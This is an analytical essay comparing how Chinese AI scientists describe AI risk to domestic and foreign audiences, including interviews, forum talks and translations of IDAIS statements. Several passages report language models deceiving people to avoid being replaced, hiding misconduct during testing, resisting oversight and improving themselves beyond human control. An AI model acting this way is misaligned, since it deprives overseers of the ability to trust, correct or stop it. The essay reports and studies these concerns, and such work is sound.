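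Shen first asked Zeng why he thought a pause was necessary. Zeng replied that generative AI was developing so fast that a potential risk could become a real one within weeks. He said companies were all building large models, but very few of them talked about how to prevent harm, and people were experimenting "too early and too aggressively". He thought six months would not be enough to think through the risks and guard against them, but would be far better than no preparation. He said the threat from AI was no less important than climate change and possibly more urgent.

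He was repeating the letter he had signed, but he went further by telling Chinese readers that the pause was too short. He was vaguer on loss of control. When Shen asked whether people could always keep AI under control and limit it to being a tool, he answered, "We have no choice." He then listed ethical frameworks, testing, legislation and responsible deployment, but did not describe what would happen if control failed.

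His view of the technology at the time probably explains this. He told Shen that existing AI only looked intelligent and had no real understanding, and that it could help people make decisions but could not take responsibility for them. The dangers he described in most detail were false information, the collapse of trust, and institutions that handed human responsibilities to machines. Later the same month he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, though he had said nothing similar in the interview.

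On the same page Shen quoted Liang Zheng, the vice dean of Xue Lan's institute, who was much calmer. Liang described a familiar problem, the Collingridge dilemma. Regulators can't foresee a technology's effects before it exists, and once it has spread, it may be too late or too expensive to change. People had got out of this dilemma before by adapting as they went. They fitted cars with brakes before selling them in large numbers, and were still adding safety features such as airbags more than a century later.

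Liang admitted that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies, but he thought governments were keeping up. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by April 2023 Italy had banned it and China had published draft rules requiring reliable training data, disclosure of AI-generated content, and liability for harm. He also thought large models were far from real intelligence, and said that if intelligence were a ball, they would be its outer layer.

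Chinese readers could find both Zeng, who had signed the pause letter, and Liang, a prominent sceptic of its urgency, in an official newspaper. The two disagreed in 2023, partly about how capable the systems were. Liang later signed the 2025 call for red lines, so he either came to agree with Zeng or saw no conflict between adapting step by step and banning a few things outright.

Shen's main article on the same page made the letter Zeng had signed sound milder than his own answers did. She paraphrased the letter's questions, including whether people should build minds that might surpass and replace them and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. She then told readers that the signatories were not really troubled by the prospect of AI surpassing human intelligence, and feared instead that it would take the meaning out of human life. That claim is hard to reconcile with the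 questions she had just listed.

### Zhang Ya-Qin in Global Times

Zhang Ya-Qin's March 2025 interview is the best evidence for the claim that the scientists play down the danger at home. He compared AI risk with nuclear weapons, but he named "AI isolation" as the greatest risk and said that technical risks could be overcome. The rest of the conversation partly explains this emphasis. Chen interviewed him at the Boao Forum, an annual conference on the Chinese island of Hainan, and began with Zhang's recent prediction that robots might outnumber people in ten years. Chen then asked how this would change the way people live and work.

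Zhang answered that robots would cost about as much as mobile phones and that people might work only two or three days a week. In later decades, he said, each person might have ten robots, some of them virtual, serving as companions, secretaries or drivers. He also expected "silicon-based life" to merge with carbon-based life, so that a person's IQ might be 1,200 instead of 120.

Zhang also gave Global Times readers a timetable for AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he defined as a system that does better than at least 95 per cent of people on the great majority of tasks. He expected conversation, images and video to reach human level in about five years, robots in about ten, and systems linked to living bodies in fifteen to twenty. This fits the timescale of the warning he signed in Beijing, but he left out the part about people losing control of such systems.

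Chen then reported Zhang's remarks on danger. Zhang said that the more important AI's role becomes, the higher the risk. Just before the comparison with nuclear weapons, Chen listed deepfakes, false answers and harmful content. These do real damage, but far less than nuclear war would. Either Zhang had a larger danger in mind and did not explain it, or the published article left out his explanation.

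Zhang's reassurance about technical risks is equally unclear. Chen quotes only the words "these are all problems that can be overcome". Chen wrote the lead-in about technical risks, and "these" may well refer to the deepfakes and false answers mentioned earlier, so the quotation is weak evidence that Zhang thinks researchers will solve loss of control.

In his last answers Zhang was also optimistic about access to AI. When Chen asked whether only a few powerful countries would end up with advanced robots, he said that prices would fall, as they had for computers, and that companies such as DeepSeek were already spreading the technology by releasing their models openly. The London statement he signed a year later treats open release as a particular danger, but Global Times readers heard only about the benefit. A person can hold both views, since most open models are harmless and a few might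 not be.

Overall, Zhang repeated the seriousness of what he had signed in one sentence and omitted the reasons for it. He contradicted none of it.

### Zeng Yi in People's Daily

The clearest warning in an official newspaper appeared on page 7 of People's Daily on 9 January 2026. Peng Fei (2026), one of the paper's own commentators, asked Zeng four questions about superintelligence in *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, and they were well designed to draw out the danger. The Global Times website republished the conversation, and China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried excerpts for foreign readers in February.

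Peng first asked why so many scientists and public figures had signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* since October 2025, though he described its proposed ban more gently, as a postponement. Zeng did not say whether he agreed with the statement. He said that AGI usually means a tool at or near human level, whereas superintelligence would surpass people in every respect and be close to a living being, with its own consciousness. Much of what it thought and did would be hard for people to understand and even harder to control.

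He said people hoped that such a system would be "super-altruistic", but asked what would happen if it turned out "super-evil". He cited research in which some existing language models had used deception to avoid being replaced, and some had hidden their misconduct when they detected that they were being tested. He argued that if today's systems already did this, superintelligence would be worse.

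The Beijing signatories had this danger in mind when they included deception among the red lines, and the Shanghai statement of July 2025 describes it in present systems. Zeng is not listed among those who signed the Shanghai statement, but six months later he made its central argument in the Central Committee's newspaper. His point about consciousness is more disputable, but the argument doesn't depend on it. A system without consciousness could still deceive its testers, as he implied on CCTV when he explained the OpenAI break-in as problem-solving by bad methods.

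Peng then asked, as people often do, why superintelligence should be different when every great technology had caused trouble at first and people had always learned to keep the benefits and avoid the harm. Zeng answered that earlier technologies were tools, while superintelligence might have a mind that surpassed ours, and that the central risks were failed alignment and loss of control. Alignment means getting an AI system's goals to match human values. Zeng argued that a very capable system would magnify even a small mismatch until the results were catastrophic, and that it would also have learned from the large amount of bad human behaviour recorded online.

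Asked how to govern superintelligence, Zeng said that safety had to be its "first principle" and that developers must never weaken safeguards to improve a model's performance. He said repeated rounds of attack, defence and evaluation could deal with short-term problems such as privacy leaks and false information. He doubted that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the main method for aligning current models, would work on superintelligence. In this method, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind the raters prefer. Zeng hoped that a superintelligent system could develop empathy and moral intuition for itself. This is a research ambition and not yet a method, and he offered no evidence that it would succeed.

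Finally, Peng said that some developed countries had "the accelerator pressed to the floor", and asked how the world could avoid a blind race. Zeng called for an international body with real power to act. He said that building the first superintelligence might not require international cooperation, but making it safe for everyone would. He praised China's Global AI Governance Initiative and used the formula of coordinating development and security. He ended by saying it was better to slow down a little and lay solid foundations for safety than to rush for quick results and lead human society into irreversible ruin.

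A reader who stopped at the Party formula, just before that sentence, would have misjudged the interview. Zeng named the danger and its mechanism, and proposed going more slowly as a remedy. He repeated what he had signed, and was more specific than the IDAIS statements about the limits of current alignment methods.

It is also much more alarming than his Wenhui Daily interview, partly because Shen asked about chatbots and Peng about superintelligence. But Zeng had also changed his description of existing systems. In 2023 he called them tools that only looked intelligent, and in 2026 he said they deceived people to avoid being replaced.

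### Xue Lan with People's Daily

Xue Lan's interview with People's Daily came out at the end of July 2026, after the World AI Conference. Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter that translates Chinese policy debates, published it in English. The interviewer, Yang Qiaochu, asked about a much wider range of topics than Peng had, and many of her questions were about China's role in the world.

She said that people in many other countries still seemed anxious about AI, and asked about their main concerns. Xue said that they worried about fake content and about the technology getting out of control. He attributed the anxiety to history, because Europe and the United States had gone through the painful early stages of past industrial revolutions, while new technologies had reached China only once they were mature. This sounds as if he was starting to argue that foreign fears are exaggerated.

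Xue did not make that argument. When Yang asked whether Chinese policy was meant to respond to problems or prevent them, Xue divided the risks into malicious use, loss of control, and AI's wider effects on society. He called loss of control "the most concerning one" and said that both it and malicious use had already begun to emerge. Yang said that governance was therefore largely about preparation, and Xue agreed. He said that society once had decades to adapt to new technologies, but that today one could arrive "like a tsunami". They then discussed whether AI would weaken human creativity.

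Much of the middle of the interview is praise. Xue admired President Xi's "vision and foresight", said that no other country was as proactive in guiding AI, and described the Communist Party as particularly good at learning. He declined to comment further on the United States, except to say there was little reason to expect more from it on AI governance. But he was wary of companies, including Chinese ones by implication. He said that society could not simply let the developers of large models push it along, and that the wealth from AI should not all go to them.

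At the end, Xue returned to the subject of control, saying that people often describe AI as a partner but that humanity must keep ultimate control over it. He told Yang that concern was growing that the most advanced models had already entered a dangerous phase, and that more and more people in the industry were asking whether to "hit the pause button". When Yang asked whether a pause could work, Xue didn't answer, but described the fear behind the question, which was that AI might begin to improve itself continuously without human engineers, so that nobody could know how capable it would become. "That is a stage that must be avoided," he said.

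Xue gave People's Daily readers the Beijing red line on self-improvement in everyday language and explained the reason for it. He also ranked loss of control above misuse, while the joint texts don't rank the two. He didn't mention extinction or a catastrophe for humanity, and he didn't propose a rule or a test to keep developers from reaching the stage he wanted to avoid.

The praise is longer than the warning, and a hurried reader might remember only the praise. But Xue did not suggest that Chinese leadership had removed the danger, and his remarks on self-improvement apply to developers in any country.

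### Which dangers are missing

The table compares the four interviews with the list of dangers in the Beijing red lines. It also includes loss of control and catastrophe because they appear so often elsewhere in the IDAIS statements.

| Danger | Zeng, Wenhui Daily, 2023 | Zhang, Global Times, 2025 | Zeng, People's Daily, January 2026 | Xue, People's Daily, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | asked about it; answered in general terms | no | yes | yes |
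| AI deceiving developers or testers | no | no | yes | no |
| AI copying or improving itself | no | no | no | yes |
| AI seeking power | no | no | no | no |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | no | no | no | only "malicious use" in general |
| Cyberattacks | no | no | no | only "malicious use" in general |
| Catastrophe for humanity | compared with climate change | compared with nuclear weapons | yes | no |

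In these four interviews, none of the three men discussed AI-assisted weapons or hacking, but two of them warned at some length about systems that people can't control. If the scientists replaced "safety" with "security" when they spoke to Chinese audiences, weapons and cyberattacks would instead be the dangers most likely to remain in official newspapers. Terrorists and hackers are ordinary subjects for a state concerned about its security, and they are easy to warn about without questioning the technology itself.

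The pattern may not hold beyond these four interviews. Zeng gave two of them, he is the most outspoken of the six, and journalists who want a warning know to call him. All four also took place before the OpenAI break-in became a major story in China. When CCTV covered the break-in that September, it treated cyberattacks and loss of control as the same subject.

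## What they say in the financial press, at public panels and in Chinese journals

Some of the plainest warnings in Chinese appear at government forums, in journals and at conferences, which reach far fewer people than state television. In March 2024 Zhang Hongjiang told a forum organised by a State Council research centre that AI could lead to human extinction. Zhang Ya-Qin has written for Chinese scientists about models that deceive people and resist oversight, and Andrew Yao has told the financial press about AI becoming hard to control. Most of these warnings were short passages in longer talks about technology and growth, and reporters often left them out.

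### A public panel in Beijing

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from a public discussion that The Intellectual (知识分子), a non-profit science platform, hosted in Beijing in late March 2024. Its three panellists, Xue Lan, Zhang Hongjiang and ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, had signed the Beijing red lines about two weeks earlier. The speakers, city and month were the same, so the main differences were the audience and the format. The anonymous analyst Bit Wise published a full English translation, *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (2024), in the newsletter ChinaTalk. The translation is mostly by machine, so the exact wording is uncertain, but the order of the topics and the length of each discussion are clear.

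The moderator was Zhou Zhonghe, an evolutionary biologist who edits The Intellectual. He opened by asking whether Sora, OpenAI's new video generator, understood the laws of physics. He then moved on to the design of large models, the jobs AI would replace, how far off AGI was and what schools should teach. The discussion then turned to open-source models and China's position in AI. People in the audience asked about selling software abroad, the cost of chips and whether the state could pool the country's computing power. The event lasted nearly two hours, and the exchanges about safety take up less than a tenth of the translation.

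The panellists disagreed most sharply about commercial prospects. Li thought Chinese companies could still do well with small models built for particular uses. Zhang Hongjiang replied that general models would keep taking over the work of specialised products, and gave the example of translation software, which he said had died after ChatGPT. He expected models to continue improving as developers made them larger, and said people who thought this approach would soon hit its limits weren't real practitioners. The panellists agreed more about what was holding China back, and worried more about talent and the weak links between universities and companies than about chips and data.

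When Zhou asked how to deal with the risks of open-source models, Zhang Hongjiang answered that open and closed models both carried risks, but that open ones were easier to check, and that any model released in future should pass a safety certification. He recalled hearing at a closed-door AI meeting that 95 per cent of research and development spending on nuclear power equipment goes on safety. He asked whether the share in AI shouldn't be 10 or 15 per cent, "because this technology may also lead to human extinction".

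Nobody responded to that remark. Zhou then asked Xue whether open source could serve as a safeguard. Zhang had repeated the most alarming claim in the Beijing statement, but only to argue for a bigger safety budget. Even the higher of his two figures was less than half the share he had endorsed at Ditchley.

Xue talked about misuse, saying people who intended to do evil would find a way with either kind of model, so governments needed a system for stopping them, as they do with biotechnology. Later he called for a global mechanism to prevent and control AI risks as soon as possible. He did not mention loss of control, which he described to People's Daily in 2026 as the most concerning risk. He may have become more worried about it by then, or he may have focused on misuse because the question was about open source and misuse is the usual argument against it.

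None of the three mentioned the red lines, although they had signed the text that same month and Zhou asked about safety more than once. The Intellectual publishes through a public WeChat account, so anyone in China who follows science could have come across Zhang's remark about extinction, but only after reading a long way.

### The China Development Forum

Zhang Hongjiang gave a much fuller warning on 24 March 2024 at the China Development Forum in Beijing. The State Council's Development Research Center organises the forum, and one of the centre's deputy directors chaired the session. According to the China Development Research Foundation's Chinese summary of the keynote (2024), Zhang said developing AGI would bring risks that might even lead to human extinction.

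Zhang took much of his reasoning from Geoffrey Hinton. He argued that AGI would soon surpass people in every respect because digital systems can learn from each other and pass everything they have learned to the next system. He compared human learning to a nearly flat line and machine learning to an exponential curve. Once the two crossed, he said, people would no longer be able to keep up, and newer machines would take over any work that replaced the lost jobs. He said a system that could improve itself frightened him most, more than unemployment.

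Zhang wanted red lines, better governance and more research on technology to stop AI from crossing those lines. He said the world could avoid the disaster only if scientists and policymakers in different countries worked together. The Beijing statement makes essentially the same argument, and its first red line concerns self-improvement, the danger he stressed most.

Most of the keynote was still about progress. Zhang described large models as future brains for robots and as a new kind of operating system. He also offered a new version of Moore's law, the rule of thumb about how fast chips improve, in which the cost of running a model falls to a tenth every four months. Both his fear and his optimism came from his expectation that larger systems would keep getting more capable.

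Zhang was evidently willing to raise extinction in front of Chinese officials. He gave the danger several paragraphs at the forum and half a sentence on The Intellectual's panel, probably mainly because he chose his own subjects at the forum but had to follow Zhou's questions on the panel. He may also have had the foreigners in the forum's audience in mind, since one of the forum's purposes is to show foreigners that China is open for business, and foreign executives spoke the same afternoon.

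Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan sat on a panel at the same event. According to the foundation's summary, Zhang Ya-Qin expected the spread of AI to bring three kinds of risk over the next five years: false information, greater damage from today's errors once AI moved into machines and living bodies, and risks from connecting models to financial systems, the military and power grids. He proposed labels for AI-generated content, a legal owner for every robot, stricter rules for some uses than for others, more research on risk, and red lines. He cited the Beijing statement by name for the red lines, two weeks after signing it.

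Yicai Global, the English service of the Shanghai financial outlet Yicai, made the same remarks sound calmer. Its report opened with Zhang's proposal that developers spend 10 per cent of their funds on studying risk, then gave his view that the risk of AI models was "still manageable", though it would increase rapidly as AI spread to machines and living bodies. The report did not mention the red lines, and the foundation's writers left out both the 10 per cent proposal and the reassurance. Anyone who read only one of these accounts would misjudge how worried Zhang was, and in this case the official Chinese account makes him sound more worried.

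He had raised the subject with business leaders that February, before the Beijing meeting. China Daily's *CEF guests share ideas on building China's new development pattern* (2024) summarises his message to the China Entrepreneurs Forum as a call for more governance of the most advanced models.

At the China Development Forum, Xue talked about why it is hard to make rules for AI. He said that laws change more slowly than technology, and that sometimes companies don't know what worries the government most and officials don't understand what the technology might do. He added that guarding against the misuse of AI costs much more than misusing it. He also thought that no single country or organisation could govern AI, and that rivalry between China and the United States made cooperation harder. He wanted more international research on safety, but the summary contains nothing from him about systems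 escaping human control.

The panellist who raised that danger was Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining executive. He warned that without regulation a rapidly improving, superintelligent species would overtake people, and he wanted humans to have a way to take control if something went wrong. The foundation published his remarks in Chinese with the rest of the discussion.

### Zhang Ya-Qin in his own words

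Zhang Ya-Qin's own Chinese texts are better evidence of his views than other people's summaries. In a 2024 text posted by his institute, Tsinghua AIR, he again lists three risks, and the third is existential risk (生存风险), which he compares with nuclear weapons and pandemics. In the foundation's summary, the third was the connection of models to finance, the military and power grids. Either Zhang chose a milder list for the forum or the foundation's writers left out the most alarming item.

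In the same text he disagreed with technologists who want to build the systems first and let governments regulate them afterwards, saying that by then it might be too late. He told his readers about the Ditchley and Beijing meetings and repeated the Ditchley demands for registration, red lines and rapid shutdown. He also speculated about the benefits, expecting people to play the piano with their brain waves within ten years and humans and machines to merge within fifty or a hundred.

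Zhang repeated part of the Beijing statement in *人工智能发展的一些观点* (2024), an article dated 6 June. Most of it covers technical trends and driverless cars. It ends with five recommendations, including one to set red lines against catastrophic risks. Zhang quoted the statement's first two red lines, on self-replication and power seeking, and replaced the other three with an ellipsis. Much as in the newspaper interviews, readers learn about machines that escape human control but not about AI-assisted weapons or hacking. He may have stopped after two only because the list was long.

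A year later Zhang wrote an editorial for 科技导报 (*Science and Technology Review*), a Chinese journal for scientists in all fields. Four of the five sections of *抓住人工智能大机遇* ("Seize the great opportunity of AI", 2025) match its title. Zhang wrote that the length of the tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every seven months, while the cost of running models was falling by 90% a year. He expected eight to ten companies worldwide, three or four of them Chinese, to dominate the most advanced general models by 2026. He advised China to concentrate on efficient, cheap models and on uses in particular industries.

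The remaining section, on danger, is much more specific than his Global Times interview of the same year. Zhang wrote that the risk of people using AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm had risen from "low" to "medium", though he didn't say whose scale this was. He also wrote that model deception, escape from constraints and resistance to human oversight were becoming more prominent, especially as new versions came out. He expected the spread of agents to make AI's behaviour harder to predict and to set off chain reactions. He thought the world was meanwhile getting worse at managing the risks.

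The passage on deception makes much the same claim as the Shanghai statement, which he had signed that July. His examples for Global Times readers in March had been much milder. His views may have changed over those months, or he may have thought scientists would find the detail useful. He did not mention extinction or red lines in the editorial, and the remedies he proposed were general, such as more global cooperation and new forms of governance.

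Chinese specialists could also read a stronger text with his name on it. On 27 May 2024, a week after "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" appeared in the American journal *Science*, Tsinghua University's School of Public Policy and Management published a full Chinese translation in *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* (2024). This is the paper that Zhang, Xue and Yao co-wrote before the Seoul summit, warning of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI. Few people outside the field read a policy school's website.

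### Andrew Yao on AI that is hard to control

In July 2025, just after signing the Shanghai statement, Yao discussed the danger with a journalist at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Jin (2025) reported the conversation for Yicai in *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*. The published summary of Yao's CCTV interview a year later contains no warning.

Yao, whose field is the theory of computation, told Jin that AGI was arriving faster than people had expected. He said this made safety more important, because AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms. Designers can often prove mathematically what a traditional algorithm will do, but nobody can do this for a large neural network. Yao also said that several experts expected AI to become smarter than people once AGI arrived, which would make it difficult to control.

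Yao attributed the point about control to other experts, although he had just signed a statement about it himself. He added that people everywhere could live better if governments and developers handled safety well, and that Shanghai could become a world centre for this work. His remarks were milder than the statement he had signed, but they included the main danger.

Jin's article is in English, so it doesn't show what Yicai's Chinese readers saw. No Chinese version of the interview is available, but there are two other accounts of what Yao said at the conference. GMT8 Press's *Yao Qizhi* (2025) reads like a translation of a Chinese news report and has nearly the same remarks, including the one about control. It also quotes him as calling safety governance long-term, systematic and theoretical work.

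*WAIC2025：AI加速重构产业生态* (Song and Chen, 2025), the other account, covered the conference in Chinese for an electronics industry newspaper. It reported Yao's view that AGI was coming faster than people had imagined and that safety therefore mattered more. It also reported his concern that a few countries and companies held most of the technology, and his wish for everyone to share the benefits. It left out both of his reasons for worrying about safety, and his remark about control appears only in English.

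### Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo

Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* follows three scientists through a decade of talks, interviews and papers. They are Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Zhang Bo, who helped to found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978. Most of the sources are in Chinese and on Chinese platforms, and many are speeches given to audiences in China and not promoted abroad. Logogram chose the three partly because they talk about safety more than most, so they are not typical of Chinese AI scientists. But they show that some scientists discuss superintelligence when speaking only to Chinese audiences.

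Huang has written about the subject since 2015, when he argued that there was no fundamental barrier to building a machine at least as capable as the human brain. He was hopeful about such a "superbrain", which he thought would be less narrow-minded than people, but he admitted that nobody knew "whether we'll encounter angels or devils".

In 2021 he and six co-authors published a paper in a Chinese engineering journal on the security risks of AGI. They named three sources of risk: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and the "uncontrollability of consciousness", by which they meant roughly that a system able to redesign itself could outgrow human understanding and stop obeying. They thought good behaviour in early tests would not show that a system would stay reliable. They also complained that universities and companies in China were paying more attention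 to developing AI than to making AGI safe.

Huang and his colleagues wrote their paper before ChatGPT existed and two years before the first IDAIS meeting, so they can't have been repeating the meetings' message. In his Carnegie Endowment article (2024), Sheehan treats the paper and the later lectures of Gao Wen, one of its authors, as an early sign that some of China's most influential scientists were thinking about catastrophic risks. The paper's proposed solutions are less impressive. Logogram points out that Huang and his colleagues first suggested evolutionary algorithms as a way of giving AGI human values, then wrote a paragraph later that only a full simulation of the human brain could do it.

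Like Zeng Yi, Huang signed the pause letter of March 2023. In an interview in mid-2025 he claimed that the letter was the reason OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5, which is implausible, since the company had released other major models in the meantime. He still said that the danger was real, but he argued that the right response was to strengthen defences, which he compared to building a stronger shield instead of blunting a spear because it is too sharp. This is in tension with his signing a call for a pause, and he gave no sign of having changed his mind about the letter.

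Zhou Bowen talks more about engineering than about disaster. At the World AI Conference in July 2024 he presented his "45-degree law", the principle that safety should improve as fast as capability, so that a line plotting one against the other rises at 45 degrees. He has often said that safety work lags behind capability. In a paper on the idea, he and his colleagues sorted safety methods into three layers. The first makes a model roughly follow human values, the second lets people inspect it and intervene, and the third has the model reflect on its own actions and correct them.

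According to Concordia AI, Zhou set out five levels of AGI at the 2025 conference, with safety requirements for each. Systems at the fourth level would outperform 99 per cent of human experts in many fields. Zhou is clearly preparing for systems more capable than people, but he says less than Zeng or Zhang Hongjiang about what would happen if safety fell behind.

Zhang Bo worries about systems that already exist. In a speech at the Wuzhen Internet Conference in 2022, he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when machines came close to human intelligence, but that "we have already lost control" while machines were still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks are hard to steer and explain. This is a weaker sense of losing control than the one in the IDAIS statements, since people can still switch off an unpredictable program. At the time, he considered deepfake fraud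 a serious present danger and dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons.

On other occasions Zhang Bo has used the stronger sense, saying that if machines become more intelligent than people, we will lose control over them. He has also warned of catastrophic consequences if AI develops its own consciousness. He sees a trade-off between intelligence and obedience, because a machine needs some freedom to become more intelligent. He is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security technology, so he has a commercial reason to stress such problems.

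### Zheng Nanning and the news reports

Several outlets covered the same speeches at the 2025 World AI Conference, which gives some idea of how widely such warnings are reported. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, spoke at the main forum, effectively an extension of the opening ceremony. He had briefed the Politburo on AI that April and had not previously talked in public about the safety of the most advanced systems.

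Zheng's talk was mostly about how AI had evolved, with one slide on safety and governance. According to Concordia AI, he said that AI was already showing an ability to improve itself. Once it took charge of its own training, it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that companies or countries might gain a temporary advantage by rushing AI into use, but would probably weaken human oversight. This is one of the more significant warnings on record because the country's leaders had recently consulted him.

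Song and Chen reported the speech in some detail but left out the warning. They described Zheng's four stages of AI, from systems that people programmed with expert knowledge to future machines that will understand human intentions. They also covered AI risk in the same article, reporting Hinton's warning that AGI could get out of control and bring disaster, and a call for red lines on self-replication from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. They quoted Zhou Bowen's view that development and safety matter equally, and explained his idea of built-in safety by comparing it to the human immune system. Zheng's warning was one slide in a technical talk, which made it less newsworthy than a Nobel laureate's first appearance in China.

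General readers got less detail. In *共同推进人工智能发展和治理*, a report on the Global Times website, Cui, Shen and Chen (2025) quoted Zhou on making large models an "engine" of scientific discovery. It was again Hinton who raised the problem of control, asking how to make AI extremely intelligent and still content to assist people.

Zhang Hongjiang appeared on the same website that September, in Li's (2025) report on a technology conference in Shanghai, *2025外滩大会:从数据驱动走向“经验时代” AI竞争进入新阶段*. According to Li, Zhang said that larger models were still bringing gains, estimated that big American companies would spend more than $300 billion on AI that year, and forecast an economy of interacting agents. The report gives him only a few lines, so it can't show whether he also talked about danger.

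His warning about extinction at the China Development Forum mainly reached the people in the room and the few who read the organisers' summaries. The same is probably true of Zheng's slide. Zhang Ya-Qin's editorial and Huang's paper were for scientists, and only the discussion hosted by The Intellectual was clearly meant for a wider public. Chinese newspaper readers who did not follow AI closely would have been more likely to hear about loss of control from Hinton, or from Zeng Yi in People's Daily.

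## How the same text reads in Chinese and in English

Several of the scientists' warnings exist in both Chinese and English. The speaker and occasion are the same in both versions, so any difference comes from a translator or an editor. The biggest difference is in Zeng Yi's People's Daily interview of January 2026, where the English version is milder.

### Zeng Yi's interview in China Daily

China Daily ran its English excerpts on 13 February 2026, five weeks after the original. The editors took out Peng Fei's questions and joined Zeng's answers into a column. They kept nearly all his proposed remedies and cut mostly from the first two answers, where he explained why superintelligence would be dangerous.

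In Peng's original, Zeng cites findings that models deceive people to protect themselves (采取欺骗等方式以自保) and, more shocking to him, that models deliberately hide misconduct during testing (故意掩盖不当行为). The China Daily editors cut both findings, and in their version his question about a "super-malevolent" machine is followed directly by "It is this sense of uncertainty that causes concern." An English reader would think Zeng was worried about a hypothetical machine, when his argument started from the behaviour of existing ones.

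The editors also cut the sentence 最核心风险在于对齐失败和失控, "the most central risk lies in failed alignment and loss of control". The word 失控 ("loss of control") occurs four times in the Chinese interview, twice in Zeng's answers and twice in Peng's questions, but the phrase never appears in the English excerpts. They keep only Zeng's remark that the thoughts and actions of superintelligence would be "even harder for humans to control" (更难以被人类控制), translated as "less controllable".

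Most of the smaller changes go in the same direction. Zeng called safety a "first principle" that nobody could delete or violate (不可删除,无法违背), and in English this became "the first priority". He wanted an international body with the power to carry out decisions (有执行力), which the translator rendered as "effective". His last sentence warns of a danger that is 万劫不复, an idiom for ruin lasting ten thousand ages. The English version describes the situation as "irreversible and perilous".

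But some of the English is as strong as the Chinese, or stronger. People's Daily used a headline about why the world is paying attention to superintelligence, while China Daily used "Better slow than sorry". In its editor's note, China Daily wrote that the open letter called for a temporary "prohibition", a stronger word than Peng's "postpone" (暂缓). The excerpts also keep Zeng's warning of "catastrophic consequences" and his doubt that human feedback can align superintelligence.

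The English version dropped a criticism of other countries. In Chinese, Zeng said that "developed countries that possess advanced technology" (掌握先进技术的发达国家) had a special responsibility to prevent reckless development. China counts itself as a developing country, so the phrase is aimed mainly at the United States. China Daily's English version says "countries with advanced AI technologies", which includes China. It also omits Peng's questions, including his complaint about developed countries with the accelerator to the floor.

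The editors didn't explain their choices. They may have needed a shorter text, or thought that foreign readers had already heard about deceptive models. They probably weren't trying to hide the danger, given the headline they chose.

### The IDAIS statements

Of the early IDAIS texts, the Ditchley statement of 2023 is the best for checking a translation, because CHAI published all of it in both languages. Both versions contain all the main demands. In the strongest sentence, AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity" in English, but 将对全人类构成生存性风险 ("will pose a risk to the survival of all humanity") in Chinese. The character 将 often just marks the future, so Chinese readers might not notice the missing "may", but the translator didn't soften the warning. The line about future systems escaping human control altogether is equally blunt in Chinese (完全脱离人类的控制).

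One demand is a little stricter in Chinese. In the English version, developers "should" demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction that their systems will not cross red lines. In the Chinese version, they "must" prove this "in order to obtain the regulators' approval" (以获得监管机构的批准), which sounds more like a licensing requirement.

One phrase is softer in the Chinese version. The English warns that even aligned AI could "destabilize or disempower existing institutions", while the Chinese uses "social mechanisms" (社会机制) for "institutions". A common Chinese word for institutions, 制度, can also refer to the political system, so the translator may have avoided it.

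A difference in a single word is weak evidence, though, because two translators can easily choose differently. The first sentence of the Ditchley statement refers to "unacceptable risks to humanity". The Chinese version that CHAI published calls these risks "intolerable" (不可容忍), while the Chinese quotation on *International Dialogues on AI Safety* calls them "unacceptable" (不可接受). Both come from the organisers or their partners and were meant for Chinese readers.

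Omissions from news pages matter more. Tsinghua AIR, Zhang Ya-Qin's institute, printed the entire Ditchley statement in its Chinese report, including the sentence on existential risk. Its English report, *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), is a single paragraph that quotes one sentence and doesn't mention existential risk or systems escaping human control. The quotation includes the phrase "intolerable risks", which isn't in the official English version, so someone at the institute probably translated it back from the Chinese.

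The Chinese report of the Venice meeting also opens with stronger wording than the English one. The Chinese version, which Tsinghua AIR reposted from the organisers' WeChat account, says in its first paragraph that the scientists called for joint action on "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险). The organisers' English version, which Tsinghua AIR also posted, opens with a call to address "AI risks".

For the Beijing statement, *International Dialogues on AI Safety* gives the same passage in both languages, and the two match closely. It says that scientists and governments helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe during the Cold War, and that humanity must now avert another catastrophe. The English "coordinate" becomes "cooperate" (合作) in Chinese, while "catastrophe" is translated with an equally strong word (灾难). The passage includes none of the statement's demands, so it can't show whether the Chinese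 version has the same rule on international audits and market access.

That page quotes a different sentence from the Shanghai statement in each language. The English one is the claim that some of today's systems already undermine their creators' control. The Chinese one is 确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制, "ensure the alignment and human control of advanced AI systems". A reader comparing the two could easily conclude, wrongly, that someone replaced an accusation with a goal for Chinese readers.

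In a report for the Global Times website, *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*, Gu Yu (2025) told Chinese readers about the "risk of loss of control" (失控风险) in the first paragraph. Gu then said there was evidence that existing AI systems deceive their human developers (欺瞒人类开发者), and that more intelligent systems might escape human control or fall into the hands of criminals, with catastrophic risks.

Gu was less accurate about the earlier Beijing statement. Gu's report said the signatories wanted to put a "tightening spell" on AI, like the one that restrains the Monkey King in the novel *Journey to the West*, to keep people from misusing it (被滥用). The text IDAIS published attributes the risks to "misuse and loss of control", and several of its red lines are about what an AI system does by itself. A Chinese reader who relied on Gu would have understood the Shanghai statement fairly well but thought the Beijing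 one was about misuse.

### The London statement

The London meeting ended on 19 April 2026. Tsinghua AIR published its Chinese report on 27 May, and the English report appeared on the website of Andrew Yao's institute on 3 June. The Chinese headline says that the scientists want to prevent AI-driven attacks from causing "large-scale harm to society" (对社会造成大范围危害). The English headline says only that Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders signed a declaration.

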